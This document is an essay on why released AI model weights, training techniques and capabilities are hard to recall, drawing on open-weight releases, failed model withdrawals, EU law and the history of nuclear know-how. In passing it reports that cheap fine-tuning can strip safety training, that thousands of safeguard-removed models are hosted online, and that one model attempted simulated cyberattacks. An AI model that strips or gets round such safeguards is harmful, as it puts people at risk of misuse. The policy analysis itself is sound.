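# The irreversible spread of AI capabilities and the choices of later generations

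## What is released and what cannot be taken back

Some AI developers sell access to a model that stays on their own computers. Others publish the model itself, or the methods they used to build it, and anyone can then keep a copy. Publication is hard, and often impossible, to undo, so whoever publishes partly decides for later generations, who had no say. How much this matters depends on technical facts about what spreads and how long it lasts, and on the older ethical question of what people living now owe to those who come after them.

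The release of one model in the summer of 2026 shows when a developer loses control of its model. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced a large language model, Kimi K3, in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* and made it available that day through its website, its apps and an interface for programmers. It promised to publish the full weights, the numbers that make up the model, by 27 July.

For those eleven days K3 ran on machines that Moonshot controlled. Every public request passed through them, so the company could watch for misuse, ban an account, add a filter, or change the model for everyone at once. Within days of the launch, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, demand had outrun Moonshot's computing capacity and the company stopped accepting new subscriptions. It could have done the same to limit misuse. Moonshot could also have postponed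 publishing the weights, retrained the model first, or dropped the plan. Less than two days before the planned release, the download page, Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026), still showed a countdown and no weights.

On 23 July the British and American government institutes that test AI models published a joint evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It found that K3's safeguards had not kept it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the simulated network had no active defenders, so the result was not alarming. Still, it reached Moonshot while the company could act on it.

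Moonshot published K3's weights on schedule. In a note written that day, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, Willison (2026) recorded that the download was 1.56 terabytes and that seven companies were already offering the model through a single marketplace. A complete copy in a third party's account on Hugging Face, the site where developers post their models, has the same date. Earlier that month, while the weights were still private, the British institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI) listed what a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights: the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses come to light, control who has access, and withdraw the model. Moonshot can still do all of this with the K3 on its own servers, but not with anyone else's copy.

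AMD, the chip maker, had a tested configuration for running K3 ready for release day, which suggests that some partners had the files early. K3's developer can ask a handful of known partners to delete the files and check that they did, but it has no list of the people who downloaded K3 after the release.

### Weights and access

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers and a much shorter program that combines those numbers with the user's text. Before training, the numbers are useless. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers a little at a time until the model is good at predicting what comes next. The finished numbers are called the weights, and they contain nearly everything the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

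K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot stores them at about four bits each, so they take up some 1.4 terabytes, which is most of the download and fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Running the model takes much more hardware. AMD's configuration used eight of its data-centre processors for a single instance, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, puts the hardware for running the most capable models at full capacity in the millions of dollars. Training costs even more. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with nominees of more than thirty countries, puts it at hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. A release is hard to take back because copying the model is almost free, however expensive it was to train or is to run.

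With hosted access, the user sends text to the developer's machines and gets text back, and the weights never leave those machines. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish other arrangements, such as models that no outsider can use, services that let customers adapt a model without receiving its weights, and releases that include the training data and code. Only the last kind is "open source" in the usual sense, and Willison notes that Moonshot consistently describes K3 as "open weight" instead.

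Releasing the training data and code along with a model's weights hardly affects recall, because the developer cannot retrieve copies of the weights either way. It matters more for what later people can do with a copy. They can run, modify and build on an open-weight model, but without the data and training code they cannot rebuild it and can only partly examine where its behaviour came from.

### A file, a technique, a capability

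Diffusion is the spread of weights, techniques or capabilities to actors beyond those who first had them. The K3 release made several things available, and they differ in whether and how they can be taken back.

A model's weights are a file. Someone either has an exact copy or does not, and in principle an authority could find and delete every copy.

A technique can spread without the weights file. On the day it released K3's weights, Moonshot also published a technical report on how it had trained the model, along with some of the software it had used, according to its statement in Wallstreetcn's *Kimi K3开放日* ("Kimi K3 open day"). One of the methods in K3 is Kimi Delta Attention. A language model normally keeps a record of every earlier piece of a text while it works through the rest, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. Kimi Delta Attention replaces this record with a store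 of fixed size. For each new piece of text, the model looks up what the store already holds for it and adds only the difference between that and the new information, while older entries fade.

By November 2026 another developer had adopted the method, Kimi Delta Attention, in its own, much smaller model. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports gains of roughly two to six percentage points in mathematics over an earlier method of the same family, so the model combines Kimi Delta Attention with ordinary attention in a ratio of three layers to one, almost exactly the mixture in K3. Moonshot had published a fast implementation of the method before K3's release day. Deleting every copy of K3 would therefore leave the technique in published papers, other people's software and the knowledge of engineers who have used it.

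A capability is something a model can do, regardless of the file or technique behind it. It spreads when many actors can each produce it independently. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, includes a test in which models look for errors in research papers. K3 found 48.8 per cent of the known errors. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from a different company and just over a quarter of K3's size, found 51.5 per cent, and it caught 42 of the 47 most serious errors where K3 caught 32. Each model took this one test only once, and similar scores do not make the two models interchangeable. But by November 2026, losing K3 would have been only an inconvenience to somebody who wanted this particular job done. To remove the capability from circulation, an authority would have to deal with every model that has it and every developer able to train another.

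### How irreversible is irreversible?

When people call a release irreversible, they mean that they could not get back to a situation relevantly like the one before it, which is a matter of degree. Strictly speaking, every act is irreversible because the past does not change, but nobody minds that Moonshot cannot undo the fact that it announced K3.

The reversibility of a decision can be measured by how much money, time and coercion it would take to undo it. A decision is completely irreversible if no amount of these would be enough. Coercion is included because some reversals that require little money would involve searching private computers or banning discussion of a published method, and a society may reasonably give that more weight than the expense.

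How hard a release is to reverse also depends on what one wants to restore. If the aim is to keep casual users from coming across K3, a few hosting sites could largely achieve this by taking the files down. Bengio and colleagues regard such removal as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but they add that a motivated actor can still get a copy if anyone has stored the model locally or posted it elsewhere.

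Ordinary commercial and trade law could be used to stop companies from selling K3 as a service. Moonshot AI's licence allows anyone to copy, modify, distribute and sublicense the model free of charge, and has no clause for recalling copies. But a business that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement before it can use K3 commercially if its group takes in more than 20 million dollars in any twelve months. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* points out that almost every cloud platform that resells models is over that threshold. It adds that a government might struggle in court to forbid a download, but could much more easily forbid a contract with a Chinese company.

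Ensuring that nobody outside Moonshot holds K3 would be nearly impossible. Deleting a copy is easy, but searchers would have to find every one, including those whose owners have strong reasons to hide them, and would never know whether they had finished. Whether partial removal is enough depends on the harm to be prevented. Removing K3 from ninety-five per cent of its holders may be enough if the concern is millions of careless users, but it does little against a single capable attacker, who is likely to be among the remaining five per cent.

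Foreclosure means taking a choice away from later people, or making it so difficult or expensive that it is no longer a real choice. An action that is hard to reverse is not necessarily a serious foreclosure. When Moonshot published K3, it foreclosed a future in which it alone controlled the model. The size of that loss depends on whether anyone would have wanted that future, and whether it would have been worth having once GLM-5.3 was also available. Governments can still regulate commercial hosts and restrict the sale of processors, and Webster observes that Beijing has the means to stop Chinese companies from publishing more models.

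This permanence is also useful. AISI says one benefit of open weights is that they give people a dependable base that no provider can change or discontinue. A hospital or laboratory that builds on K3's weights need not fear that Moonshot will switch the model off, because Moonshot cannot withdraw weights it has already released.

### Who comes later

Successors are people who must live with a decision they had no part in. The word covers next year's regulators, the generation now in school or soon to be born, and people who will live centuries from now. People arguing about irreversible release tend to switch between these groups, but an argument that holds for one may fail for another.

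If a regulator has a year to prepare the defences of a power grid or a banking system, a release that comes six months earlier takes away half of that time. People who argue that a release changes little because someone else would have published something equivalent six months later therefore concede most of what the regulator cares about. To people living in 2400, whether a capability became common in July 2026 or January 2027 will matter only if something happened in the interval and lasted, such as a catastrophe or a political order that nobody afterwards managed to dislodge.

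Keeping K3's weights private would leave the decision about releasing them to people who will know more, such as next year's regulators, who will have seen how attackers and defenders used models like it. The next generation will know far more, but K3 will very probably be obsolete by then. They will instead inherit the techniques, the companies and laws that grew up around open models, and the habit of publishing or not publishing. People centuries from now will know the most, but no policy on K3, however cautious, could preserve this decision for them in any useful form.

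The complaint about having no say is stronger for people further in the future. Regulators can object before a release, and the British and American institutes tested K3 before its weights were public. Children can object only through others, and the unborn cannot object at all. But the later people live, the smaller their stake in any particular weights file. It therefore seems a mistake to combine the regulator's stake with the unborn person's lack of a say and treat the result as one party's complaint.

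Little of this came up in the dispute over open weights that K3 set off that July, which focused on competition and national security, judging by Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. But anyone deciding whether to release a more capable model than K3 will face the question of whether irreversible diffusion gives a special reason for caution towards later people, beyond the ordinary reason not to cause harm. If a release would do more good than harm, permanence does not obviously count against it, since the good would be permanent too. The case for a special reason has to rest on something else, most plausibly on what people may still learn, or on later generations' claim to make certain choices for themselves.

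A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later. On 26 July Moonshot could still choose whether to publish K3's weights, but by 28 July it could no longer keep them private. But withholding may have effects that later publication can't reverse, because other people go without the model for months and those who do have such models can strengthen their position in the meantime.

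## Why published weights persist

Published weights persist because many people keep copies and can use them without the developer's help. Some want a model that no provider can switch off, some want to adapt it, and a few collect withdrawn models as others collect old software. As these copies multiply and change, the developer loses one means of control after another.

### From the first download to the private copy

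*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) points out that a developer loses control of a copy as soon as someone downloads it. The developer can no longer monitor that copy. If it later finds a flaw in the safeguards, it can still publish a repaired version, but only people who want the repair will install it, and someone using the model for fraud presumably will not.

After a developer publishes weights, other people put up mirrors, which are copies offered for download elsewhere. Deleting the developer's page prevents new downloads only while that page is the sole source. A commercial site can take a mirror down on request, but a file shared over BitTorrent is harder to remove because downloaders pass pieces of it directly to one another and there is no central server to delete it from.

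Users also compress the weights by rounding each number to fewer bits, which loses some quality. WizardLM-2, a language model from Microsoft, has 141 billion weights. They fill about 282 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 70 at four bits, so many more people can run the compressed model. Compression also makes copies harder to find. A website can recognise a known file by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, but any change to the file changes the hash. An archive of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, holds one file with the same hash as the original and another with the numbers rounded to 16 bits. A search for the original's hash would find the first file and miss the second, although the two produce nearly the same pictures.

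Other users can fine-tune published weights by training them a little further on their own examples. This may improve the model's ability in a neglected language or stop it from refusing dangerous requests. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 worth of computing. The developer's safety tests reveal little about the altered model because the developer ran them on the original. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models advertised as having had their safeguards removed. The company took down one that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, but many others stayed up. The hosting company, rather than the original developers, therefore retains some control over these models.

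Outsiders cannot see a copy of the weights on someone's own disk, so the developer cannot find it and shut it down. The owner can publish the model again at any time.

### Models that developers tried to take back

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on the forum 4chan, and users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, asked GitHub to remove a project that helped people download the model. GitHub removed the project and every copy that other users had made of it, a total of 403 repositories. The removals did not affect the torrents. In July 2023, Meta published the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download,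 which gave people less reason to look for the leaked files.

Withheld weights may spread too. The programmer antirez, who defends open weights, notes that even a closed model is only a few terabytes of data, which one person with access and bad intentions could leak.

Microsoft acted much faster with WizardLM-2, which its researchers published in April 2024 and deleted a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had downloaded the model before the deletion and uploaded it again. In July 2026, Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B* page, which hosts one of those re-uploads, showed 9,808 downloads for the previous month and gave instructions for running the model with current software.

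Runway removed its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024, about two years after the model's release. Programs that looked for files at that address stopped working properly until their users pointed them to another copy. A community mirror soon replaced the page. The counter on Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page, apparently for monthly downloads, showed 3.77 million in April 2025 and 2.36 million in November. It can overstate the number of users because a program that downloads the file every time it starts can add to the count repeatedly. But the model was still heavily used more than a year after Runway removed its page.

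Microsoft (2025) stated on 5 September 2025 that it had removed the code for VibeVoice, its speech-generating model, after finding uses "inconsistent with the stated intent". An earlier version of the statement survives on PyPI (2025), an index of Python software, alongside a backup of the code. In it, Microsoft said it had disabled the project until it was confident that such use was "no longer possible". Taking the project down could not make such use impossible, because the person who made the backup had saved the code about two days before the deletion, and had saved the models too.

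All four models were popular, so these cases suggest that recall fails for models that people want, which are also the ones a developer or government is most likely to want back. They don't show that every published file survives, because a withdrawn model that nobody copied would hardly be remembered.

### What a legal recall can reach

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission "may request providers to" restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*, text as of 27 July 2026). Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that does not comply. The Commission's AI Office may discuss the matter with the provider before the Commission makes a request, and if the provider of a model with systemic risk offers remedies, the Commission can make them binding.

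The power applies to providers. The European Commission defines a provider as a person or body that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. This applies wherever the provider is located and whether or not it charges for the model, so a foreign company that gives its weights away is not exempt. But someone who only re-uploads another company's model has not developed it, so on a plain reading Article 93 does not let the Commission order that person to delete it.

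The Act's definition of recall also fits published weights badly. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 3* defines recall as a measure "aiming to achieve" the return of an AI system to its provider, its removal from service or its disabling. The drafters wrote this for systems held by organisations that use them, which the supplier can often contact. The definition also depends on a measure's aim rather than its success, so a provider might well comply by deleting its own page and writing to the large hosts, even if every private copy remained.

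Cancelling a licence is another possible route, though some licences rule it out. The re-uploaded WizardLM-2 carries the Apache 2.0 licence, whose text describes its grant of rights as irrevocable. The MIT licence doesn't mention revocation, but *vibevoice-models*, a VibeVoice mirror on Hugging Face, maintains that it "remains in force on the released weights". People who downloaded the leaked LLaMA had no licence for Meta to cancel, so Meta relied on copyright. GitHub's *DMCA Counter Notification via Email* (2023) argues in response that nobody could hold copyright in LLaMA, partly because Meta had trained it on publicly available data. This was one side's legal argument and not a court's finding. A statutory ban might meet a different obstacle in the United States, where it is unclear whether weights count as speech, according to Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model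 Weights* (2026).

A developer can enforce even a valid revocation only against people it can identify and sue. A bank would probably delete its copy on its lawyers' advice, but an anonymous criminal could ignore the notice.

Unlike published weights, a hosted model can be switched off for everyone. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department informed Anthropic by letter that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide. Nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic had agreed to further safeguards, the government lifted the controls (Cody, 2026, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*), which restored access.

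Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The most likely chokepoints are the chips and data centres that large models need. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, complains that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. This dependence also gives regulators leverage, since data centres have known owners and keep needing new chips. Regulators have the most leverage over companies that serve a large model to millions of customers, and little over someone who runs a small or heavily compressed model on a computer they already own.

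### What does decay

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's availability from practical access to it. Anyone could download Llama 3.1 405B, for example, but running it on one's own hardware took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, even with the weights compressed to eight bits. At about $25,000 each, the processors cost about $200,000, not including servers. The processors for DeepSeek v3 cost $256,000. People could avoid this expense by renting machines or by using a distilled model, a smaller one trained to imitate the larger. Some of DeepSeek's distilled models ran on a personal computer, though with weaker performance.

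Practical access also depends on upkeep. A website may remove a page, and new operating systems may not run old software. *VibeVoice CoreAI*, hosted on Hugging Face, is a user's conversion of the withdrawn speech model for a test version of Apple's 2026 software, with a warning that the files may need converting again for the final version. If nobody cares enough to do such work, the weights remain intact but become hard to use, and if the skills for running old models also disappear, a surviving file may be of little use to anyone.

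The price of running a given model tends to fall as chips improve and users find better ways to compress it, so more people can afford to run an old model even as fewer want to. If hardware requirements protect the public when a model is released, that protection may not last ten years.

Published models usually stop being useful before they stop being available. WizardLM-2's makers rated it only slightly behind a GPT-4 model from late 2023. Its Hugging Face page gives a score of 22 per cent on the hardest level of a set of competition mathematics problems, far below what leading models manage in 2026. It is still easy to obtain, and the commercial host Featherless offers it ready to run (*WizardLM 2 8x22B*, 2024), but newer models are better for most purposes. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has declined more unevenly. While its main mirror stayed busy, a copy of the archive copy recorded three downloads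 in a month in July 2026. That copy would be enough to restore the model if all the others vanished.

### Obsolete models that remain dangerous

If an old model is dangerous only because it is ahead of the defenders, better defences can make it harmless. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. Such attacks depend on that delay, so the same model has less to exploit if the browser maker delivers its fixes faster.

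Other dangers depend on whether a model is good enough for a task that does not get harder. A model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon will still be able to do so in 2035, even if newer models are much better, because the biology will not have changed. In 2025 it was uncertain whether any model had reached this level. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. In a published copy, these safeguards stay as they were at release while people learn better ways around them.

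In *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, Mcmurchie (2026) expects that someone in 2035 will find the safeguards of Claude Fable 5.2, and of an imagined open equivalent, trivial to defeat. This seems hasty for the hosted Fable, since Anthropic can update or retire the model. The worry is sounder for an open equivalent, but if removing its safeguards costs a few hundred dollars now, nobody has to wait until 2035 to do it.

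An old model adds little danger if anyone can obtain a newer one that is better at the same harmful task. It matters more if later governments succeed in restricting the newer models, because the old one is then the best that a malicious person can get. Its release may therefore limit what those restrictions can achieve, even if hardly anyone has used the model for years.

Later generations can still reduce the danger from published weights without altering or deleting them, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA or developing vaccines. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that closed models have stayed about six months ahead of open ones, which gives people time to prepare. The essay makes this point about the risk of AI systems seizing control, and treats human misuse as more troubling. Six months of warning would also help against misuse, but the defences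 built in that time would have to keep working for as long as anyone kept a copy of the weights.

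## How techniques and know-how spread and can be lost

Kimi K3's methods would outlast every copy of the model, but even widely known techniques may be lost. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would in an important, though qualified, sense have uninvented nuclear weapons. They were blunter in a newspaper article of the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, which called the common saying that nobody can uninvent the bomb "largely wrong".

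### What the documents leave out

Explicit knowledge consists of words, diagrams, equations or computer code, so people can copy it without meeting its author. Tacit knowledge is skill that people pass on through practice and that nobody has fully written down. Most adults can ride a bicycle, but hardly any could teach a child to ride one using only written instructions. The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea in mid-twentieth-century Britain, partly for political reasons. Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Polanyi opposed state planning of science and held that a government could never possess what only practising scientists knew.

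Documents that exist in thousands of copies will survive almost anything short of social collapse, but a skill is lost if its last practitioners die without training anyone. Later people may recover it, as some archaeologists believe they have recovered Stone Age flint-working, but only by trial and error. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995; reprinted with light changes in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, 1996) argue that relearning a lost skill may be no easier than learning it the first time. They suggest that a break of about two generations might be enough to lose the skill of making nuclear weapons.

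Their earliest evidence comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. Some of the physicists thought the bomb would be easy to build once they had enough uranium or plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, wrote in 1942 that the theoretical work would probably take three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones. The first plans for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000.

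Most of the trouble was practical. Plutonium from reactors gave off far more stray neutrons than the physicists had expected, which ruled out the simple method of firing one piece into another. The laboratory had to squeeze a ball of plutonium with a shell of explosive instead. Its staff had to learn to cast this explosive without cracks or bubbles and to set it off at every point at almost the same instant, and nuclear physics was little help with either task.

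Designers still needed such craft when they had computers. By the late 1980s American designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines of code. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, and designers told them that the programs left out important physics. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured force of the explosion came within 25 per cent of it. Designers needed judgement to know which results to trust, and newcomers acquired it by working beside experienced colleagues. The interviewees reckoned that a new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One estimated that the whole United States had about fifty good designers. Another had tried and failed to write a classified textbook on the subject.

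Most of these witnesses opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had an interest in concluding that no program could replace experience, which would be a reason to keep testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the importance of judgement, and that the laboratories' computer specialists never claimed that the programs were enough. A more serious difficulty is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on highly refined weapons, in which small errors matter more than they would in a heavier, cruder bomb.

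The spread of the atomic bomb to other countries is better evidence about simple weapons. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, handed over a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists spent four years copying it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain tried to copy the same bomb with help from Fuchs and others who had worked on the original, and took five years. The British team could list the components but did not know how to make many of them. It changed the design twice and ended up filling gaps in the explosive with adhesive tape. China, whose Soviet advisers told it little about weapon design, took about nine years. Pakistan reportedly received a proven Chinese design and still needed several years to master it. Iraq bought furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and relevant software abroad, but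 by 1991 it still had no settled, practical design.

These durations are weaker evidence than they seem, because each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, a huge industrial undertaking, and nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. Their first tests also seem to have succeeded, which counts against the view that the skill is almost impossible to acquire at a distance. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, failed in its first two tests even though it could read everything Los Alamos had written, but it had deliberately tried a new material. The history supports the fairly modest claim that written plans save later builders much less work than one would expect.

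Plans are easier to obtain. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a secret experiment at Livermore in which three young physicists with no weapons experience had to produce a credible design from unclassified material alone. They succeeded, but only in producing a design on paper, which the British already had.

### Rebuilding is easier than inventing

Anyone who tried to rebuild the atomic bomb after a long break would have a great advantage over the Manhattan Project, because they would know that it works. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this as a limit on their argument. Before Hiroshima the Soviet government paid for only a modest research effort, and afterwards it gave the bomb top priority. Britain's successful test in 1952 weakened the French belief that only a superpower could build one. The American government's history of the Manhattan Project, published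 in 1945, revealed that the project had produced both plutonium and the right kind of uranium, so Soviet scientists could safely concentrate on plutonium first. This sort of knowledge can be stated in a sentence or two, and it is hard to imagine a policy that would make people forget it.

Bomb builders can also borrow skills from related fields. Reactor engineers know how to handle plutonium, and makers of armour-piercing weapons know how to shape an explosion. MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out that someone with stolen material might make a crude bomb without most of the skills they describe. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" that causes early failures, higher costs and delay but will probably not stop a determined state. The delay still gives other governments time to respond.

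The United States has since lost and recovered part of its own know-how. In the 1980s it made a secret material called Fogbank, which it needed again two decades later to refurbish a submarine-launched warhead. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the responsible agency lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make it. The auditors, quoted in the Herald, said the agency had kept few records and almost all the expert staff had retired or left. The problem cost $69 million and delayed the programme by at least a year. The agency solved it and, in answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, maintained that the new Fogbank was as good as the old, if not better.

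Fogbank shows how quickly an organisation can lose a skill without meaning to. It also suggests that recovery is fairly cheap when the gap is short, the owner is rich and the rest of the industry still exists. None of these conditions would hold after two generations of disarmament.

MacKenzie and Spinardi had also worried that an end to nuclear testing would erode designers' judgement. Benjamin Sims, of Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke later studied how the laboratories responded. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) recounts that they describe the response as a process of repair. After the last American test in 1992, the laboratories reorganised their work around simulation and new experimental equipment, at great expense, and persuaded sceptics that this could keep the existing warheads reliable. On this account, tacit knowledge lasts as long as people maintain it.

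The same laboratories did much worse at preserving the ability to carry out a test. From 1993 the government required them to be ready to hold one within two to three years. A 2021 study by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which Ritchie cites, found that the test teams had long since dispersed and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. One former Los Alamos manager thought the country would have to reinvent the whole process. The government had paid for readiness exercises and kept a list of retired experts, but the exercises evidently did not maintain the skills as well as real tests had.

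### More than knowledge

When a country gives up a technology, it loses more than tacit knowledge. Ritchie treats a nuclear arsenal as a system of materials, competencies, institutions and meanings that someone has to keep together. Materials include factories and equipment as well as plutonium. Competencies are what people know how to do. Institutions are the organisations and routines that combine materials and competencies, and meanings are the beliefs that make people want the arsenal and think it legitimate.

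All four weakened in the United States during the 1990s, although nobody had decided to disarm. The Soviet threat, which had given the weapons their purpose, disappeared. Senior officials lost interest, experienced staff left, and the closure of one plant forced the country to stop producing its newest submarine warhead. Ritchie calls such a decline weak while the parts remain and someone could reassemble them, and strong once the parts are gone. The American government intervened before the decline became strong, and it is still paying for the interruption. Time reported that Los Alamos received $4.6 billion in one year under the Biden administration, 130 per cent more than five years earlier, as the country resumed making warheads after three decades.

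Disarmament can make rebuilding nuclear weapons much harder, but not impossible, even after a steep decline in know-how. Ritchie thinks a state willing to accept any sacrifice and delay could probably rearm, especially if it still had nuclear power stations.

### The parts of an AI capability

Papers and code are the part of AI least likely to disappear, because so many people have copies. A later government could ban teaching the subject, but the basic discovery would be as easy to remember as the fact that the atomic bomb works. That discovery is that a large enough network trained on enough text becomes good at a wide range of tasks.

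Training recipes are more fragile. A recipe covers which texts to use and in what proportions, how fast to adjust the weights, and what to do when training goes wrong. Developers publish some of this, but a technical report such as Moonshot's on K3 omits the training data and can't record every judgement the engineers made. People who inherited only the report would be in roughly the position of the British bomb team, though they would learn faster. A weapons designer had to wait for one of a few very expensive tests, whereas an AI engineer can try an idea on a small model within hours. The exception is problems that appear only at full scale, where every attempt is expensive.

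Engineering skill could be lost in the same way. People learn mainly by practice how to keep thousands of processors working together for weeks and how to notice early that a training run is going wrong. If nobody trained a large model for thirty years, most of those who knew how would have retired. But universities and small companies would presumably go on training small models, and other industries would still run data centres, so a new team could recruit people with related skills.

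Engineers also keep moving their skill into tools. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Now laboratories buy a machine and train people to use it. Software makes this even easier because the tool is free to copy. For example, Moonshot's fast implementation of Kimi Delta Attention spared other developers the difficult job of writing one. A technique preserved in software can remain usable after everyone who could have written it from scratch is gone.

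Chips and data centres are the part of AI capability most likely to be lost. Processors fail or become outdated, and making advanced ones takes specialised factories whose staff have years of experience. The comparison with nuclear weapons is closest here, because the supply of plutonium and enriched uranium has always been the main obstacle to new nuclear states. But hardly anyone outside the nuclear industry needs enriched uranium, while hospitals, banks and weather services all need computers. A society that kept making good chips for them would keep much of what it needed to return to AI.

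The institutions around AI and people's attitudes toward it are new and could change quickly. Investors may withdraw, companies may stop publishing, or the public may come to see some uses as shameful. Any of these would slow development long before anyone forgot how to build AI systems.

### A skill that anyone can copy

A downloadable model is an exception to this pattern because it stores practical skill in a file. In 1996 MacKenzie described tacit knowledge as a major barrier to putting human knowledge into artificially intelligent machines. That was a fair description of programs whose makers had to write out an expert's rules one by one. Language models avoid the problem by learning from examples, so nobody has to state the rules. What a model has learned resembles tacit knowledge in that nobody could turn its weights into instructions for a person to follow, but anyone can copy it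 exactly.

The weapons laboratories' computer programs could also be copied, but they were of limited use without people who had spent ten years learning when to distrust them. Someone who downloads a model such as K3, which can look for errors in research papers, can use that ability the same day and needs to know only how to run the software. MacKenzie and Spinardi's route to uninvention, in which skilled people retire without training successors, therefore does not work for skills that a published model already has.

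The skill of making models may still be lost. People who had K3 but nobody able to train its replacement would resemble a country that had inherited nuclear warheads but had nobody who could design them. They could use what they had, and a model that writes good code would help them relearn the rest, but they might not be able to judge its advice well. Something similar happened when the United States suspended nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961. As older staff left, younger ones came to trust their computer programs completely. A test after the pause showed that they had badly underestimated how much ageing affected the weapons.

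A model also cannot transfer physical skill. Even if it describes perfectly how to cast an explosive, the user still has to cast it. Fuchs's diagram had the same limitation, but a model can suggest what went wrong after a failed attempt. Researchers have to test how far this makes up for the lack of an experienced teacher, and the answer will probably change as models improve.

### What giving up a capability would take

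Whether later generations could give up an AI capability depends first on the hardware it needs. If only a very large model has the capability, and only a data centre can run that model, they could give it up by closing or restricting data centres. The weights would survive on people's disks but be of little use. In Ritchie's terms this would at first be a weak decline, because anyone who reopened a data centre could load the old files. It would become a strong decline only once the suitable processors had worn out and the factories that made them had closed or switched to other products.

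This would have to happen before the capability could run on ordinary computers. After that, governments would have to search private machines or limit how powerful a computer anyone may own. Most societies would accept such measures only for the worst capabilities.

Later generations who wanted to abandon an AI capability would also need to deal with the people who know how to build it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian work and bought uranium from dismantled warheads to use as reactor fuel. Ritchie presents this as a case of inventing new institutions to close down old ones. A programme to abandon an AI capability might similarly pay engineers to do other work and buy up specialised processors. It would also need inspectors, who could hardly recognise a forbidden training run without knowing how to carry one out, so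 some of the expertise would have to be preserved to abandon the capability safely.

Above all, most people would have to continue not to want the capability. Ritchie considers stigma the most durable protection, and notes how hard it would be for a country like Britain to make slavery or chemical warfare respectable again. Lasting stigma is more plausible for a narrow capability with few legitimate uses, such as designing a more infectious virus, than for one that people rely on every day. Finding weaknesses in software, for example, helps both attackers and the programmers who fix those weaknesses. A society that gave up this skill would lose the repairs, and would be safer from other people's attacks only if those people gave it up too.

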